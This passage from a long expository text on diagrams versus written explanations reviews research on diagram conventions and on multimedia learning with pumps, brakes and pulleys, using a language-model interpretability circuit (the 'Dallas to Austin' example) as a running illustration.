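The result shows that some diagrams can help with alternatives. It also fits Stenning and Oberlander's theory, because they count the suggestion of movement in a still picture as one way to make it cover several situations. An empty slot shows where a piece could go, so the reader can see both the alternatives and what it would mean for Raphael *not* to be in Tacoma. The box icon allowed the same five situations, but the reader had to remember its meaning and imagine Raphael outside his oval.

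Bauer and Johnson-Laird compared a carefully designed diagram with two bare sentences. They did not test a list of the five situations in words, which might also have helped, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the diagram from the benefit of setting out the alternatives.

### What conventions add, and what they cost the reader

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams and Diagrammatical Reasoning* (2001) recounts how logicians have spent more than a century adding conventions to Euler's circles. In 1881 John Venn complained that Euler's circles show how groups actually relate and cannot show our "imperfect knowledge" of those relations. In Venn's own diagrams, the overlapping circles give no information about the groups until somebody shades the regions known to be empty. (Stenning and Oberlander use shading the opposite way, to mark regions that must have somebody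 in them.) Venn's shading made it possible to mark absence, but the circles no longer showed at a glance which groups share members.

Charles Peirce wanted to express "or" as well. Shaded areas are awkward to join, so he wrote *o* in an empty region and *x* in an occupied one, and drew a line between two marks to mean that at least one of them is correct. This works well for two marks, but Peirce could join only individual marks. To draw "either all A are B and some A are B, or no A are B and some B are not A", he had to rearrange the statement into four smaller "or" statements, each drawn as a linked pair of marks. One pair links an *x* and an *o* in the same region, which means only that the region is either occupied or empty. Peirce admitted to "a great complexity in the expression".

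In 1994 Sun-Joo Shin restored Venn's shading, kept Peirce's *x*, and expressed "or" by drawing a line between whole diagrams. Shin proved that this system, Venn-II, is equivalent to monadic predicate logic, which deals with the properties of individual things. It cannot express relations between things, such as one part acting on another, so it is not enough for describing a mechanism.

Peirce also invented *existential graphs*, which can express relations. The earlier 2001 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams* notes that logicians have proved them equivalent to a predicate language. Writing two statements side by side asserts both, and a closed curve denies whatever is inside it. "P or Q" becomes a curve around two smaller curves, one containing P and the other containing Q. The reader has to work out that "P and Q are not both false" means "P or Q", which is harder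 than reading "or".

People who have learned the same conventions also use them differently. *Proof styles in multimodal reasoning* (Oberlander, Cox and Stenning, 1996) describes students on a logic course that used Hyperproof, a program that combines sentences with pictures of blocks on a board. In these pictures, a small paper bag stands for a small block of unknown shape, which covers three cases, and a cylinder with a question mark stands for a block of unknown size and shape, which covers nine. The paper compares in detail how two students solved the same problem. One, who had done well on an earlier test of problems that often call for a table or diagram, used these abstract symbols a lot. The other, who had scored lower, mostly tried one fairly concrete arrangement after another. Across the class, students who had scored higher on the test tended to write longer and more accurate proofs,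 but these differences were not statistically reliable.

Conventions become less useful as they multiply. Stenning and Oberlander imagine a chess diagram in which a pawn's position means only that the pawn is somewhere in that half of the board. With one pawn, this is easy to remember. With a second piece, the drawing also shows which of the two is nearer the edge, and the reader has to know to ignore that. If some positions are exact and others aren't, the reader needs a list of exceptions, which is much like a written list of what is known about the pieces.

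### Both or either: two arrows in the Dallas diagram

A node-link diagram leaves open some things that a pictorial diagram would settle, such as how inputs combine. In the Dallas circuit, *Texas* and *say a capital* both have arrows to *say Austin*, but the drawing does not show whether *say Austin* needs both inputs or whether either is enough.

| *Texas* | *Say a capital* | *Say Austin*, if it needs both | *Say Austin*, if either is enough |
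|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | on |
| on | off | off | on |
| off | on | off | on |
| off | off | off | off |

On the Dallas prompt itself both inputs are on, and the two rules agree. They disagree if a researcher suppresses *Texas* and leaves *say a capital* alone. If *say Austin* needs both, it switches off. If either is enough, it stays on. (This ignores the shortcut from *Dallas* for the moment.)

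Most readers will assume the first rule because they know that Austin is not the answer to every question about capitals. The arrows don't show which rule applies, so someone looking at two unfamiliar groups of features would have no basis for choosing.

A writer can settle the matter with one sentence: "*Say Austin* becomes active only if *Texas* and *say a capital* are both active." The person drawing can use a gate symbol from electronics, which a reader has to have learned:

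```
 Texas ----------+
                 +--[AND]--> say Austin
 say a capital --+
```

Labels on the arrows also work if they state the logic, such as "required" on both arrows or "enough alone" on both, but not if they give only the strength of each arrow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each input contributes 2 when it is on. If *say Austin* becomes active above a threshold of 3, it needs both inputs, but if the threshold is 1, either is enough. The arrows and their strengths are the same in both cases, so the diagram has to show the threshold too.

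The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of arrows into a node. If every arrow matters and can only help activate it, two arrows are compatible with two rules, three with nine, and four with 114. *Say Austin* has three arrows, counting the shortcut from *Dallas*. Under one of the nine rules, it needs *say a capital* and either *Texas* or *Dallas*, so suppressing *Texas* alone would not switch it off.

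Experiments can narrow this down. Lindsey and colleagues pushed groups of features below zero and measured the effect on the rest of the circuit. Suppressing *Dallas* weakened *Texas* and *say Austin*, left *say a capital* mostly unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing *say a capital* made it give answers that weren't capitals. The model's answer therefore seemed to depend on both branches. The evidence about *say Austin* itself is weaker. With a threshold of 1 in the example above, removing one input would cut its total from 4 to 2 without switching it off, so a drop in activity is compatible with either rule.

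The choice of test also affects which arrows get into the diagram. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) compares two methods. *Noising* starts from a normal run of the model and corrupts connections, while *denoising* starts from a corrupted run and restores them. Noising can miss arrows where either input is enough, because the other input keeps the target on. Denoising can miss arrows where both inputs are necessary, because restoring one does not turn the target on. Without a stated convention, a missing arrow in a published circuit may therefore mean that there is no influence, that the researchers left out a weak one, or that their test could not detect it.

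The paper also describes a third kind of gate, an *adder*, which sums its inputs' contributions. Circuits like the Dallas one show some evidence of this. Patel and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on 100 similar questions, half about US states and half about countries. Switching off the intermediate group, such as *Texas*, made the right answer less likely, and doubling its activity made the right answer more likely. Doubling would not affect an all-or-nothing gate whose inputs were already on, although some of the increase could have come through *Texas*'s direct arrow to the output. If the contributions do add up, neither "both" nor "either" is quite right, and an accurate caption would give the size of each contribution and the threshold.

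## Diagram against text: experiments on pumps, brakes and pulleys

The students in Bauer and Johnson-Laird's study solved their puzzles with the diagram or the sentences in front of them. Someone learning how a machine works also has to remember the explanation and use it later. Psychologists have tested whether a drawing or a written description prepares people better for this, mostly with bicycle pumps, car brakes and pulleys.

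### What arrows add to a drawing

Heiser and Tversky (2006), in *Arrows in Comprehending and Producing Mechanical Diagrams*, gave 67 Stanford students a drawing of a car brake, a bicycle pump or a pulley system and asked them to describe it. The drawing included arrows marking the order of events for 33 of the students and had no arrows for the other 34.

Two coders, who did not know which version each student had seen, broke the descriptions into propositions, the smallest units of meaning in a sentence. For example, "The liquid brake fluid travels down the tube" contains one proposition about structure (the fluid is liquid) and one about function (it travels down the tube). The researchers also counted the kinds of verb.

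| Average per description | Without arrows | With arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Structural propositions | 1.65 | 0.52 |
| Functional propositions | 1.26 | 2.24 |
| Forms of "to be" | 1.87 | 0.84 |
| Verbs of motion, action or cause | 1.78 | 3.26 |

Both groups wrote just under three propositions on average, so the arrows changed what people wrote about but not how much. Function made up about 81% of the average description of a drawing with arrows and 43% without. Heiser and Tversky conclude that people read a drawing without arrows as mainly structural, but 43% is a fair share given that such a drawing doesn't show function directly.

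They then reversed the task by having another group of students read a description of one of the three devices and draw it, which yielded 196 usable drawings. The structural description of the brake lists where the drum, shoes, tube and pistons are. The functional one describes how fluid moves down the tube until the shoes rub against the drum and slow the wheel. Of the 93 people who read a functional description, 62 (66.7%) drew arrows, compared with 16 of the 103 (15.5%) who read a structural one. All 16 had rated their own mechanical ability and knowledge highly. The structural description of the brake mentions that the pistons "can move outward", so these readers may have drawn a movement that others missed.

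An arrow in a drawing of a device can stand for many relations, as can an unlabelled arrow in a node-link diagram. Heiser and Tversky list the order of steps, the path of a moving part, the direction of air in a pump and the direction of a force, among others. A writer would need a different word for each, such as "rotates", "pushes" or "raises". In a brake, an arrow from a piston to a shoe could show the piston's movement, the force on the shoe or what happens next. All three are true at once, so a reader who picks a meaning that wasn't intended loses little.

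### Learning from one format alone

Heiser and Tversky had already reported these two tasks in *Diagrams and Descriptions in Acquiring Complex Systems* (2002), along with a learning experiment that the 2006 paper leaves out. In that experiment, they assigned 147 students to study either a car brake or a bicycle pump. Each student received either a structural text, a functional text, a drawing without arrows or a drawing with arrows. They went through it four times at their own pace, then marked 16 statements as true or false. Eight were about structure, such as "The small pistons are adjacent to the brake shoes", and eight were about function, such as "The pistons put pressure on the brake shoes".

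Format made little difference to what students knew about structure. Those who had studied a drawing made an average of 1.76 errors out of 8 and those who had studied a text made 2.28, but this difference was not statistically reliable. The results for function were more complicated.

| Format studied | Students | Average errors out of 8 on function |
|---|---|---|
| Structural text | 33 | 3.0 |
| Drawing without arrows | 31 | 1.87 |
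| Drawing with arrows | 40 | 1.75 |
| Functional text | 43 | 1.71 |

Heiser and Tversky again found no reliable overall difference between text and drawings on these questions, with averages of about 2.3 errors for the two texts and about 1.8 for the two drawings. But the average for text combines the best format in the table with the worst. Guessing would produce about 4 errors. Readers of the structural text did only a little better than that, while readers of the functional text got nearly 80% of the answers right.

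Readers of the structural text may have done badly because they had to picture the brake from sentences about how its parts were arranged, and then work out how those parts would move. A drawing removes the first step, and a functional text removes most of the second by describing the movement.

The texts also differed in content. The structural description of the brake leaves out pressure, friction and the wheel slowing down, and a reader who doesn't already know what a brake is for could not infer all of this. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the two texts are not informationally equivalent, so some of the gap between 3.0 and 1.71 comes from missing information rather than the form of presentation.

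The same problem weakens another of Heiser and Tversky's conclusions, that people infer structure from function more easily than function from structure. Students made about as many errors on the structural questions after a functional format (2.13) as after a structural one (1.89). But the functional formats include the drawing with arrows, which shows the structure directly, and even the functional text mentions that the pistons are inside the wheel cylinders.

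The students' ability mattered more than whether they studied a drawing or text. Heiser and Tversky averaged each student's ratings of their own mechanical ability and knowledge of the device, then split the group at the median. The lower half averaged 2.75 errors on function, and the upper half averaged 1.44. After studying a drawing, the gap was wider, at 3.0 errors against 1.1. The lower half caught up only after reading the functional text. Even the lower half were Stanford students, so the experiment can't show how people with much less mechanical knowledge would do.

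Descriptions of a device contained 78% more functional propositions when the drawing had arrows, but learners who saw the arrows made only 0.12 fewer errors on average when answering questions. The two tasks may measure different things, since a student can follow an arrow and write that the fluid goes down the tube without knowing why the pistons then move. Students who could work out the movement themselves didn't need the arrows, and the arrows evidently didn't explain enough to help the others. With 31 and 40 students in the two groups, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

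### Working out motion from a still drawing

Hegarty's *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* reviews research on how people infer movement from a drawing. In one experiment, people looked at a still drawing of three pulleys connected by ropes and judged how one of them would turn if somebody pulled the free end. In a real system all three would turn at once, but people took longer to judge the middle pulley than the upper one, and longest to judge the lower one. They looked at the pulley in question and the parts before it in the causal chain, and ignored the parts after it.

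People inferring a pulley system's motion from a diagram seem to have started with the pull on the rope and worked along the causal chain one link at a time. Readers of a functional text get the same links in order, already worked out. Inferring them from a drawing is also harder for some people than for others. Hegarty reports that success on such problems correlates strongly with tests of spatial ability, but not significantly with tests of verbal ability.

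Some people also look at the wrong parts of a drawing. *Comprehension Processes in Mechanical Reasoning* (Carpenter and Just, 1989), a report to the US Office of Naval Research, describes a task in which people saw drawings of two pulley systems and decided which one needed more force to lift a weight. The height of a pulley system doesn't affect the force. When the two systems differed in height, people who scored high on a test of mechanical ability were right 90% of the time, and low scorers were right 44% of the time. This is the specificity that Stenning and Oberlander describe, since a drawing has to show some height and a sentence can leave it out.

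Carpenter and Just describe readers with low mechanical ability as "text driven". When these readers had both a text and a diagram, they relied on the text to work out which parts of the diagram to look at and what those parts were doing. High-ability readers could get the structure and function of a device from either source. This fits the learning experiment, where weaker students given a drawing with no text had to choose for themselves what to look at.

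A 1993 study by Mary Hegarty and Marcel Just taught people about a pulley system using a text, a diagram or both. According to Heiser and Tversky, either one alone was enough for people to understand how the parts were arranged, but they needed both to understand how the system moved. Heiser and Tversky add that researchers in this and similar studies usually put the information about function only in the text, so people who saw only the diagram had less information. The result therefore shows that people need information about function, but not that it has to come from words.

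Diagrams with arrows can fill part of this gap. Jian and Wu (2016) found that people could build a mental model of fairly simple motion from still diagrams with numbered arrows, but needed text for more complex motion. Numbering the arrows removes one ambiguity by showing the order of events. *Ancillary diagrams a substitute for text in multimedia resources* (2023) goes further and proposes that well-designed diagrams, still or animated, could explain much of what text now explains, with text mainly helping people interpret them. This proposal depends heavily on how well the diagrams are designed.

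### Drawings made to explain

Heiser and Tversky's drawing task showed that people add arrows when they want to convey function, but not whether they otherwise draw the device as they normally would. Huey, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Visual explanations prioritize functional properties at the expense of visual fidelity*, using six unfamiliar machines made of gears, levers or pulleys. In each machine, half of the moving parts could switch on a light bulb and the rest did nothing useful.

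Fifty people watched a 30-second video of each of six machines in use. They drew three of the machines to help somebody else operate them, and the other three to help somebody recognise them. The two kinds of drawing took about the same time and a similar number of strokes. Arrows and other symbols made up about 25% of the strokes in the explanatory drawings and 1% in the recognition drawings, although the test Huey and colleagues report for this difference is not statistically significant. Of the strokes that showed gears, levers or pulleys, 58% in the explanatory drawings showed the parts that worked the machine's light, compared with 42% in the recognition drawings. The explanatory drawings also showed the mechanical parts larger and further from their true positions.

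New groups of people then used the drawings for three tasks.

| Task | Correct with explanatory drawing | Correct with likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Match the drawing to one of six photographs | 65.4% | 81.5% |
| Pick which of two marked parts works the light | 70.2% | 72.1% |
| Choose whether to push, pull or rotate | 42.5% | 26.1% |

The explanatory drawings helped people choose an action but made it harder to recognise the machine. They didn't reliably help people find the part to act on, although people answered slightly faster with them. Huey and colleagues suggest that the people who drew them left out so many of the surrounding parts that viewers couldn't tell where the important one was. Even the gain in choosing an action was modest, since guessing among push, pull and rotate would be right a third of the time. Drawings meant to look like the machine scored below that, perhaps because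 viewers could also answer "I don't know".

This experiment has no text condition, but it suggests that the result of comparing a diagram with a text depends on which diagram is used. An experimenter who used the likenesses could conclude that drawings are poor at teaching people to operate a machine, while one who used the explanatory drawings would get a better result with the same machines. The choice of text matters too, as the gap between Heiser and Tversky's two texts shows.

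### Drawing an explanation or writing one

How much people learn may also depend on whether they draw a diagram or write a text. Bobek and Tversky (2014), in *Creating Visual Explanations Improves Learning*, gave 127 pupils aged 12 to 14 a bicycle pump, which they could operate and take apart. The pupils then explained how it worked, either in a drawing or in writing, and answered 16 true/false questions.

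Among pupils who scored low on a test of mentally rotating shapes, those who drew got 72% of the questions right and those who wrote got 61%. On the functional questions alone, the figures were 68% and 50%, the latter no better than guessing. Pupils with high spatial ability did not benefit in the same way. Bobek and Tversky report a p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if the contrast did not exist) below 0.01 for this contrast, but the test statistic they print corresponds to about 0.045, so the evidence is weaker than they suggest.

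This result differs from that of the learning experiment, in which the weaker students did worst with drawings on questions about function. The reason may be that Bobek and Tversky's pupils had already handled the pump and seen it work, so they did not have to infer its motion from a picture. Drawing it may also have made them notice what they had missed, since a missing valve is easier to spot in a drawing than in a paragraph. The drawings did include more of the pump's parts than the written explanations, though no more information about function. However, 67% of the drawings contained some writing, so the comparison isn't purely between pictures and words.

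A second study used chemical bonding, which has no visible moving parts. The pupils watched a video lesson, took a test, later drew or wrote an explanation, and then took another test. The two groups scored about the same on the first test. On the second, those who drew got 82% right and those who wrote got 63%, and this time drawing helped pupils of both high and low spatial ability. Because the pupils made their own explanations, these results do not show that they would learn more from reading somebody else's diagram.

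### The question can favour a format

All the questions in Heiser and Tversky's learning experiment were sentences, which may have favoured the students who had studied a text. Students who had studied a drawing took 5.1 seconds on average to answer a structural question, compared with 4.2 seconds for those who had studied a text. Heiser and Tversky suggest that the drawing group needed the extra time to turn a remembered picture into words. The later paper adds that researchers are likely to use the verbs in a functional text, such as "push" and "open", in their test questions. The example about pistons putting pressure on the brake shoes is close to a paraphrase of the functional text, so someone who remembered the wording could get it right without understanding the brake.

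People can also know something about a mechanism that they can't put into words. Hegarty describes a puzzle about a wide glass and a narrow glass filled with water to the same level. People have to say which would pour first if both were tilted at the same rate. They do very badly when they answer from explicit knowledge, but they are almost always correct when they close their eyes and tilt an empty glass to show where the water would start to pour. A true/false test would miss this knowledge, and diagrams might show more benefit on a test where people draw, point or move something.

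A fair comparison therefore needs questions that people can't answer just by remembering the text or the diagram. Suppose a researcher compares the Dallas diagram with the Dallas paragraph. The statement "The Texas features help to make 'Austin' likely" almost repeats the paragraph, so it favours people who read that. Asking people to mark everything that feeds *say Austin* on a blank copy of the diagram would favour those who saw the diagram. Asking what the model would probably answer if someone replaced the Texas features with California ones gives neither group the answer, although readers who easily picture such changes may still need less help from the words.

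## Adding pictures to words: what learners gain

Textbooks and manuals usually print drawings alongside text, so their writers need to know how much a reader gains from a drawing when the text already explains the mechanism. Richard Mayer, an educational psychologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has studied this question since the late 1980s. He calls the gain the *multimedia effect*, using "multimedia" to mean any combination of words and pictures, including a printed page with a diagram.

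### Mayer's account of how the gain arises

Mayer (1997), in *Multimedia Learning*, combines two older theories. From dual coding theory he takes the idea that people process words and pictures in two separate systems, one verbal and one visual. From generative theory he takes the idea that learners have to build their own understanding out of what they read and see. He adds that short-term memory can hold only a little at a time. For someone learning about a tyre pump, the process has three steps:

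1. *Select.* The learner picks out the important words, such as "handle", "piston" and "inlet valve", and the matching parts of the drawing.
2. *Organise.* The learner arranges the words into a chain of causes, in which pulling up the handle raises the piston, which opens the inlet valve and closes the outlet valve. The learner arranges the images into a similar chain.
3. *Integrate.* The learner connects the two chains piece by piece. The word "piston" goes with the disc inside the cylinder, and "the inlet valve opens" goes with the picture of the valve moving.

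Learners can connect a word with an image only if they hold both in short-term memory at once, so Mayer expects pictures to help more when the words are next to them.

Mayer tests understanding with *transfer questions*, which learners have to work out because the lesson does not state the answers. For example, a student has to suggest what could have gone wrong if somebody works a pump's handle several times and no air comes out. A hole in the cylinder and a stuck valve are both acceptable answers, but "the pump is broken" is not. A student's score is the total number of acceptable answers they give.

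The account predicts that a drawing will help more with transfer questions than with recall. A learner who has only stored the sentences can recognise them later, but explaining why no air comes out requires working back along the causal chain that the drawing helps the learner build. A learner who has built this chain should also remember its links better than incidental facts. Mayer therefore expects a drawing to improve transfer and recall of the explanation, but not memory for exact wording. He cites an earlier study of a passage about cameras, in which the students who solved problems well tended to remember how a change in one part affected another.

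In *Learning With Diagrams and Visualizations*, Menendez (2026) objects that Mayer's account does not explain how learners decide what to select from a picture, and that its design principles leave out the spatial arrangement of the elements, the basis of Larkin and Simon's argument.

### Brakes, pumps, generators and hearts

In the two experiments of Mayer's 1989 study, students who knew little about car mechanics read a passage about braking systems with labelled illustrations, illustrations without labels, labels without illustrations, or neither. Students who had labelled illustrations recalled more of the explanation and did better on transfer questions than the control groups, but they were no better at recognising sentences from the passage word for word. The theory predicts this pattern, and the control groups' results show that neither the labels nor the pictures were enough on their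 own.

A year later, Mayer and Gallini (1990) asked what the drawing has to show. In three experiments, on brakes, pumps and electrical generators, students read a passage with one of four kinds of illustration:

| Version | Names the parts | Describes the actions | Shows the device both off and on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No illustration | no | no | no |
| Parts | yes | no | no |
| Steps | no | yes | no |
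| Parts and steps | yes | yes | yes |

Only the parts-and-steps illustrations consistently improved transfer and recall of the explanation. They did not improve memory for exact wording, and the gains came mainly from readers with little prior knowledge. The result fits Heiser and Tversky's finding that a drawing without arrows leaves viewers to infer much of a device's function. However, besides having both sets of labels, the parts-and-steps version was the only one that showed the device in two states, so readers could compare the pictures and see what had moved. The experiments cannot separate the benefits of these two features.

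In 1997, Mayer summarised eight comparisons between learners given words and pictures and learners given words alone. He measured each gain as the percentage by which the first group's average transfer score exceeded the second's. The median gain was 78%, with a range from 52% to 110%. The median was 65% for the five comparisons of illustrated and plain text, and 97% for the three that added an animation to a spoken explanation.

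A 65% gain amounts to roughly three more acceptable answers per student. In four of the five experiments on text, students with illustrations gave an average of 7.3 acceptable answers, so students with plain text would have given about 4.4 if the gain was 65%. Wherever he had the data to identify them, Mayer counted only students with little prior knowledge and high spatial ability. The theory predicts the largest gains for these students, so the percentages probably overstate the gain for a typical reader.

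Kirsten Butcher's *Learning from Text with Diagrams* (2006) covers the heart and circulatory system rather than machines. Students read a text alone, with simplified diagrams that highlighted important structural relations, or with more detailed and accurate diagrams. They formed better mental models with either kind of diagram than with text alone, but learned facts best with the simplified ones. In a second experiment, students explained the material aloud as they studied. Those with diagrams made more inferences and fewer comprehension errors, and the simplified diagrams helped them most in connecting pieces of information.

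Butcher's results suggest that a more accurate diagram can be harder to learn from. A realistic drawing of a heart makes the reader decide which details matter, much as the height of a pulley system distracted Carpenter and Just's weaker participants. The results also complicate the prediction about recall, since the students both learned more facts and understood more.

### Does the drawing simply add information?

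Like Heiser and Tversky's two texts, an illustrated passage and a plain one may not contain the same information, and the gain may come from facts that only the drawings contain. Menendez raises this possibility and explains that it is hard to rule out because a drawing shows sizes, positions and other relations that would take a long text to describe.

Eitel, Scheiter and Schüler (2013), in *How Inspecting a Picture Affects Processing of Text in Multimedia Learning*, compared learning with and without a picture more fairly than most studies. Their 240-word text on a pulley system mentioned every component in the drawing, so a student could in principle work out the motion from the text alone. Only the text explained the general principle that each free pulley halves the weight and doubles the length of rope to pull. The 114 University of Tübingen students were in six groups of 19. One group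 had only the text, and another had the text and drawing side by side. Neither group had a time limit.

| | Text alone | Text beside drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension, out of 16 | 8.33 | 11.67 |
| Relations correct in a drawing from memory, out of 11 | 6.11 | 9.86 |
| Recall of statements, out of 8 | 6.09 | 6.84 |
| Time reading the text | 212 seconds | 88 seconds |
| Time looking at the drawing | none | 30 seconds |

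The figures are adjusted for differences in spatial ability between the groups. The gains in comprehension and drawing were statistically reliable, but the gain in recalling statements was not. This pattern matches Mayer's prediction, but Eitel and colleagues warn that their recall test may have been too short to detect a difference. Scores on the comprehension test's questions were also not closely related to each other.

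The students with the drawing understood more after studying for a little over half as long. They saved nearly all of this time on the sentences about how the pulleys and ropes were arranged, which took them 51 seconds instead of 155. We would expect this from Larkin and Simon's argument.

The other four groups saw the drawing before the text, for 0.15, 0.6 or 2 seconds or for as long as they wanted. Their comprehension scores were 8.16, 9.97, 9.91 and 11.55. Eitel and colleagues conclude that a glance of 0.6 seconds gives a reader a rough layout to fit the sentences into. In Mayer's account, learners build a verbal and a visual model separately before connecting them, so it does not predict that a glance would help. The evidence that a glance helps is thin, however. The p-values were 0.04 for 0.6 seconds and 0.046 for 2 seconds, and the study compared five groups with the same text-only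 group. A strict correction for five comparisons would require a p-value below 0.01, which only the two groups with unlimited time to look achieved.

Another way to make the comparison fairer is to give the text-only group something extra. The Psychonomic Society's *A picture is worth a thousand words* describes two experiments by Ortegren, Serra and England, who used lessons such as one on how lightning forms. Participants studied a text once, a diagram once, the text followed by more text repeating the information, or the text with a diagram. Repetition improved unprompted recall of the explanation equally whether it came as text or as a diagram. When participants answered specific questions, such as why lightning appears to flicker, diagrams helped, and repetition added a further benefit.

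Some of the multimedia effect probably comes from seeing the same information twice. Repetition is a poor explanation for Eitel and colleagues' results, because their students spent less time on the text when they had the drawing. But the lightning lessons tested memory for what people had studied, and Mayer expects the picture itself to matter most on transfer questions.

### How large the gain is on average

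Percentage gains are hard to compare across studies because they depend on the scoring. Researchers who pool studies in a *meta-analysis* therefore usually divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary:

$$d = \frac{\text{average with pictures} - \text{average without}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

*Hedges's g* is *d* with a small correction for studies with few participants. In the pulley experiment, students with the drawing scored 40% higher on comprehension than those with only the text. The difference was 3.34 points and the standard deviation, after allowing for spatial ability, was about 2.4, so *d* was about 1.4. With 19 students in each group, the data are compatible with values from about 0.7 to 2.1.

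Mayer (2023), in *Research Based Principles for Designing Multimedia Instruction*, reports a median *d* of 1.35 on transfer tests across his group's 13 comparisons of words with graphics and words alone.

Averages over a wider range of studies are much lower. *Effects of Adding Illustrations to Texts on Students' Science Achievement* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pooled 121 effects from 63 studies that compared science texts with and without illustrations, covering 7,621 students. The average *g* was 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.30). An earlier meta-analysis of 39 experiments on reading comprehension (Guo, McTigue and colleagues, 2020) found a *g* of 0.39. In mathematics, *Are All Domains the Same?* (Liu, Ji and Guo, 2026) compared lessons that used several representations with lessons that used one and found a *g* of 0.29, but the interval was wide, from 0.07 to 0.50.

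The last column shows where an average student with pictures would rank among the students without them, assuming scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread.

| Pooled by | What the studies compared | Effect | Average student with pictures outscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer | Words with graphics against words, on transfer tests | 1.35 (median) | 91% |
| Guo and colleagues | Text with graphics against text, on comprehension | 0.39 | 65% |
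| Liu and colleagues | Several representations against one, in mathematics | 0.29 | 61% |
| Lei and colleagues | Text with illustrations against text, in science | 0.23 | 59% |

A student without pictures would, on average, outscore 50%.

Part of the gap between 1.35 and 0.23 comes from differences in the materials. Mayer chose short explanations of causal systems, designed the drawings to show function, and measured transfer. Lei and colleagues found stronger effects in studies with these characteristics, such as cause-and-effect texts, flow or pictorial diagrams, and tests of understanding and transfer. Effects were also stronger in richer countries, in cultures more willing to accept risk, and with black-and-white illustrations. With this many characteristics compared, a few may have appeared important by chance. Studies that differ in one respect also tend to differ in others, so these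 comparisons cannot show that, for example, switching from colour to black and white would help.

Publication bias could account for more of the gap. If journals prefer positive results, small studies that find no benefit are less likely to be published. With 19 people in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if it is at least about 0.66 standard deviations. So if the true effect were 0.23 and journals published only significant gains, every published gain would be nearly three times the true effect or larger. Large replications with preregistered analyses would be the best protection against this.

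*A meta-analysis of Richard Mayer's multimedia learning research* collected 591 effects from 181 studies that Mayer and his colleagues published between 1990 and 2022. The average *g* was 0.37, and it fell slightly over the years. This figure isn't directly comparable with 1.35, because it covers every design principle that Mayer tested, such as using a conversational style. The effect of adding pictures to words was among the largest. The collection includes only peer-reviewed articles, so it omits any unsuccessful experiments that the laboratory didn't publish.

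The same meta-analysis does not fit well with the prediction that pictures help transfer more than recall. It found that text with diagrams had large and consistent effects on factual, inferential and transfer questions. Lei and colleagues, by contrast, found stronger effects on understanding and transfer. Together with Butcher's results, the evidence suggests that pictures can help people learn facts as well as solve new problems. The clearest exception is memory for exact wording, which a drawing has no obvious way of improving.

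A newcomer who reads a causal explanation with a drawing designed to go with it seems likely to gain somewhat more than the 0.23 average. A gain of 1.35 seems unlikely outside experiments designed like Mayer's.

### Beyond a short lesson on one device

Most of the experiments on devices used very short lessons. The animations of pumps and brakes in Mayer's studies lasted 30 seconds, and students saw them three times. The passages on brakes and pumps had about 750 words, and the one on generators had 2,000. Students took a test almost immediately afterward. A drawing that saves a reader two minutes of working out the layout may matter less to someone who studies the mechanism for a month and would learn the layout anyway.

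Some evidence suggests that the gain can last. Menendez describes a 2015 study by Schweppe and colleagues in which undergraduates learned about pulleys from a text alone or from a text with a picture. Those who had the picture remembered and understood more immediately afterwards and were still ahead two weeks later.

People who learn about several similar mechanisms may confuse them. Mayer, DeLeeuw and Ayres, in *Creating Retroactive and Proactive Interference in Multimedia Learning*, taught students how hydraulic brakes work, using narrated animations or annotated illustrations. Some students also had lessons on caliper brakes and air brakes. Across two experiments, those with the extra lessons did worse on questions about hydraulic brakes, by 0.37 standard deviations on retention and 0.30 on transfer. All of the lessons combined words and pictures, so pictures evidently did not prevent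 the confusion.

The devices are also fairly simple. A bicycle pump has a handful of moving parts, and one push on the handle sets off a single chain of events. The caulking gun in Lowe and Boucheix's *Ancillary diagrams*, a hand-held tool for squeezing sealant into gaps, has about a dozen components and two causal chains that work together, one to push the rod forward and one to stop it slipping back. Lowe and Boucheix argue that a reader with a text and one overview picture has to keep switching between them and converting words into spatial relations, which takes up mental capacity needed for understanding the device. If so, the benefit of combining words and pictures might shrink as a mechanism becomes more complicated, but they propose this from theory and do not test it.

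Not all pictures help. Wiley (2019) notes in *Picture This!* that many studies have found that interesting but irrelevant images can reduce understanding of a science text. *Multimedia effects in testing*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, also found that the type of picture mattered, though it looked at pictures in test questions and problems instead of lessons.

Most participants in the device experiments were university students, who read well and have had years of practice with textbook diagrams. Lei and colleagues found larger gains among students in higher grades, so younger readers may gain less. Mayer and Gallini's results suggest that the gain also depends on what the reader already knows, within any age group.

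It is also unclear how far Mayer's account applies to node-link diagrams. A drawing of a piston shows its shape and its place in the cylinder, which the word "piston" does not. The boxes in the Dallas diagram contain words, so a reader who connects "the Texas features" in the paragraph with the box marked *Texas* is matching a word with the same word. The only visual information the diagram adds is the layout of its boxes and lines. Lei and colleagues' finding that flow diagrams, which also rely on layout and lines, were among the more helpful illustrations is somewhat encouraging, but Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between types of graphic. Both averages come from school and university texts, whose diagrams are usually much smaller than a circuit graph with hundreds of nodes.

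## Linking a diagram to the text that accompanies it

According to Mayer, a picture helps only if the reader connects it to the text. How much work this takes depends on why the writer uses both formats and how the page is laid out.

### Three uses for a second format

Shaaron Ainsworth, a professor of learning sciences at the University of Nottingham, developed a framework for deciding when a second representation is worth having. In *DeFT*, she notes that many studies have failed to find the expected benefits of using several representations. She proposes that the outcome depends on their design, their functions and the reader's tasks, which give the framework its name. The functions matter most here because each makes a different demand on the reader.

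Two formats can *complement* each other by making different tasks easier. *The multiple representations principle in multimedia learning* (Ainsworth, 2014) describes an experiment in which people learned to operate a simple device. Those who had studied tables and diagrams were faster at finding faulty components, while those who had studied verbal rules were faster at finding misaligned switches. A reader with both formats only has to choose the right one for the question. In the Dallas example, the reader can use the diagram to trace what feeds *say Austin* and the paragraph to learn that *state* plays a supporting part. But if a single answer needs facts from both, the reader has to combine them.

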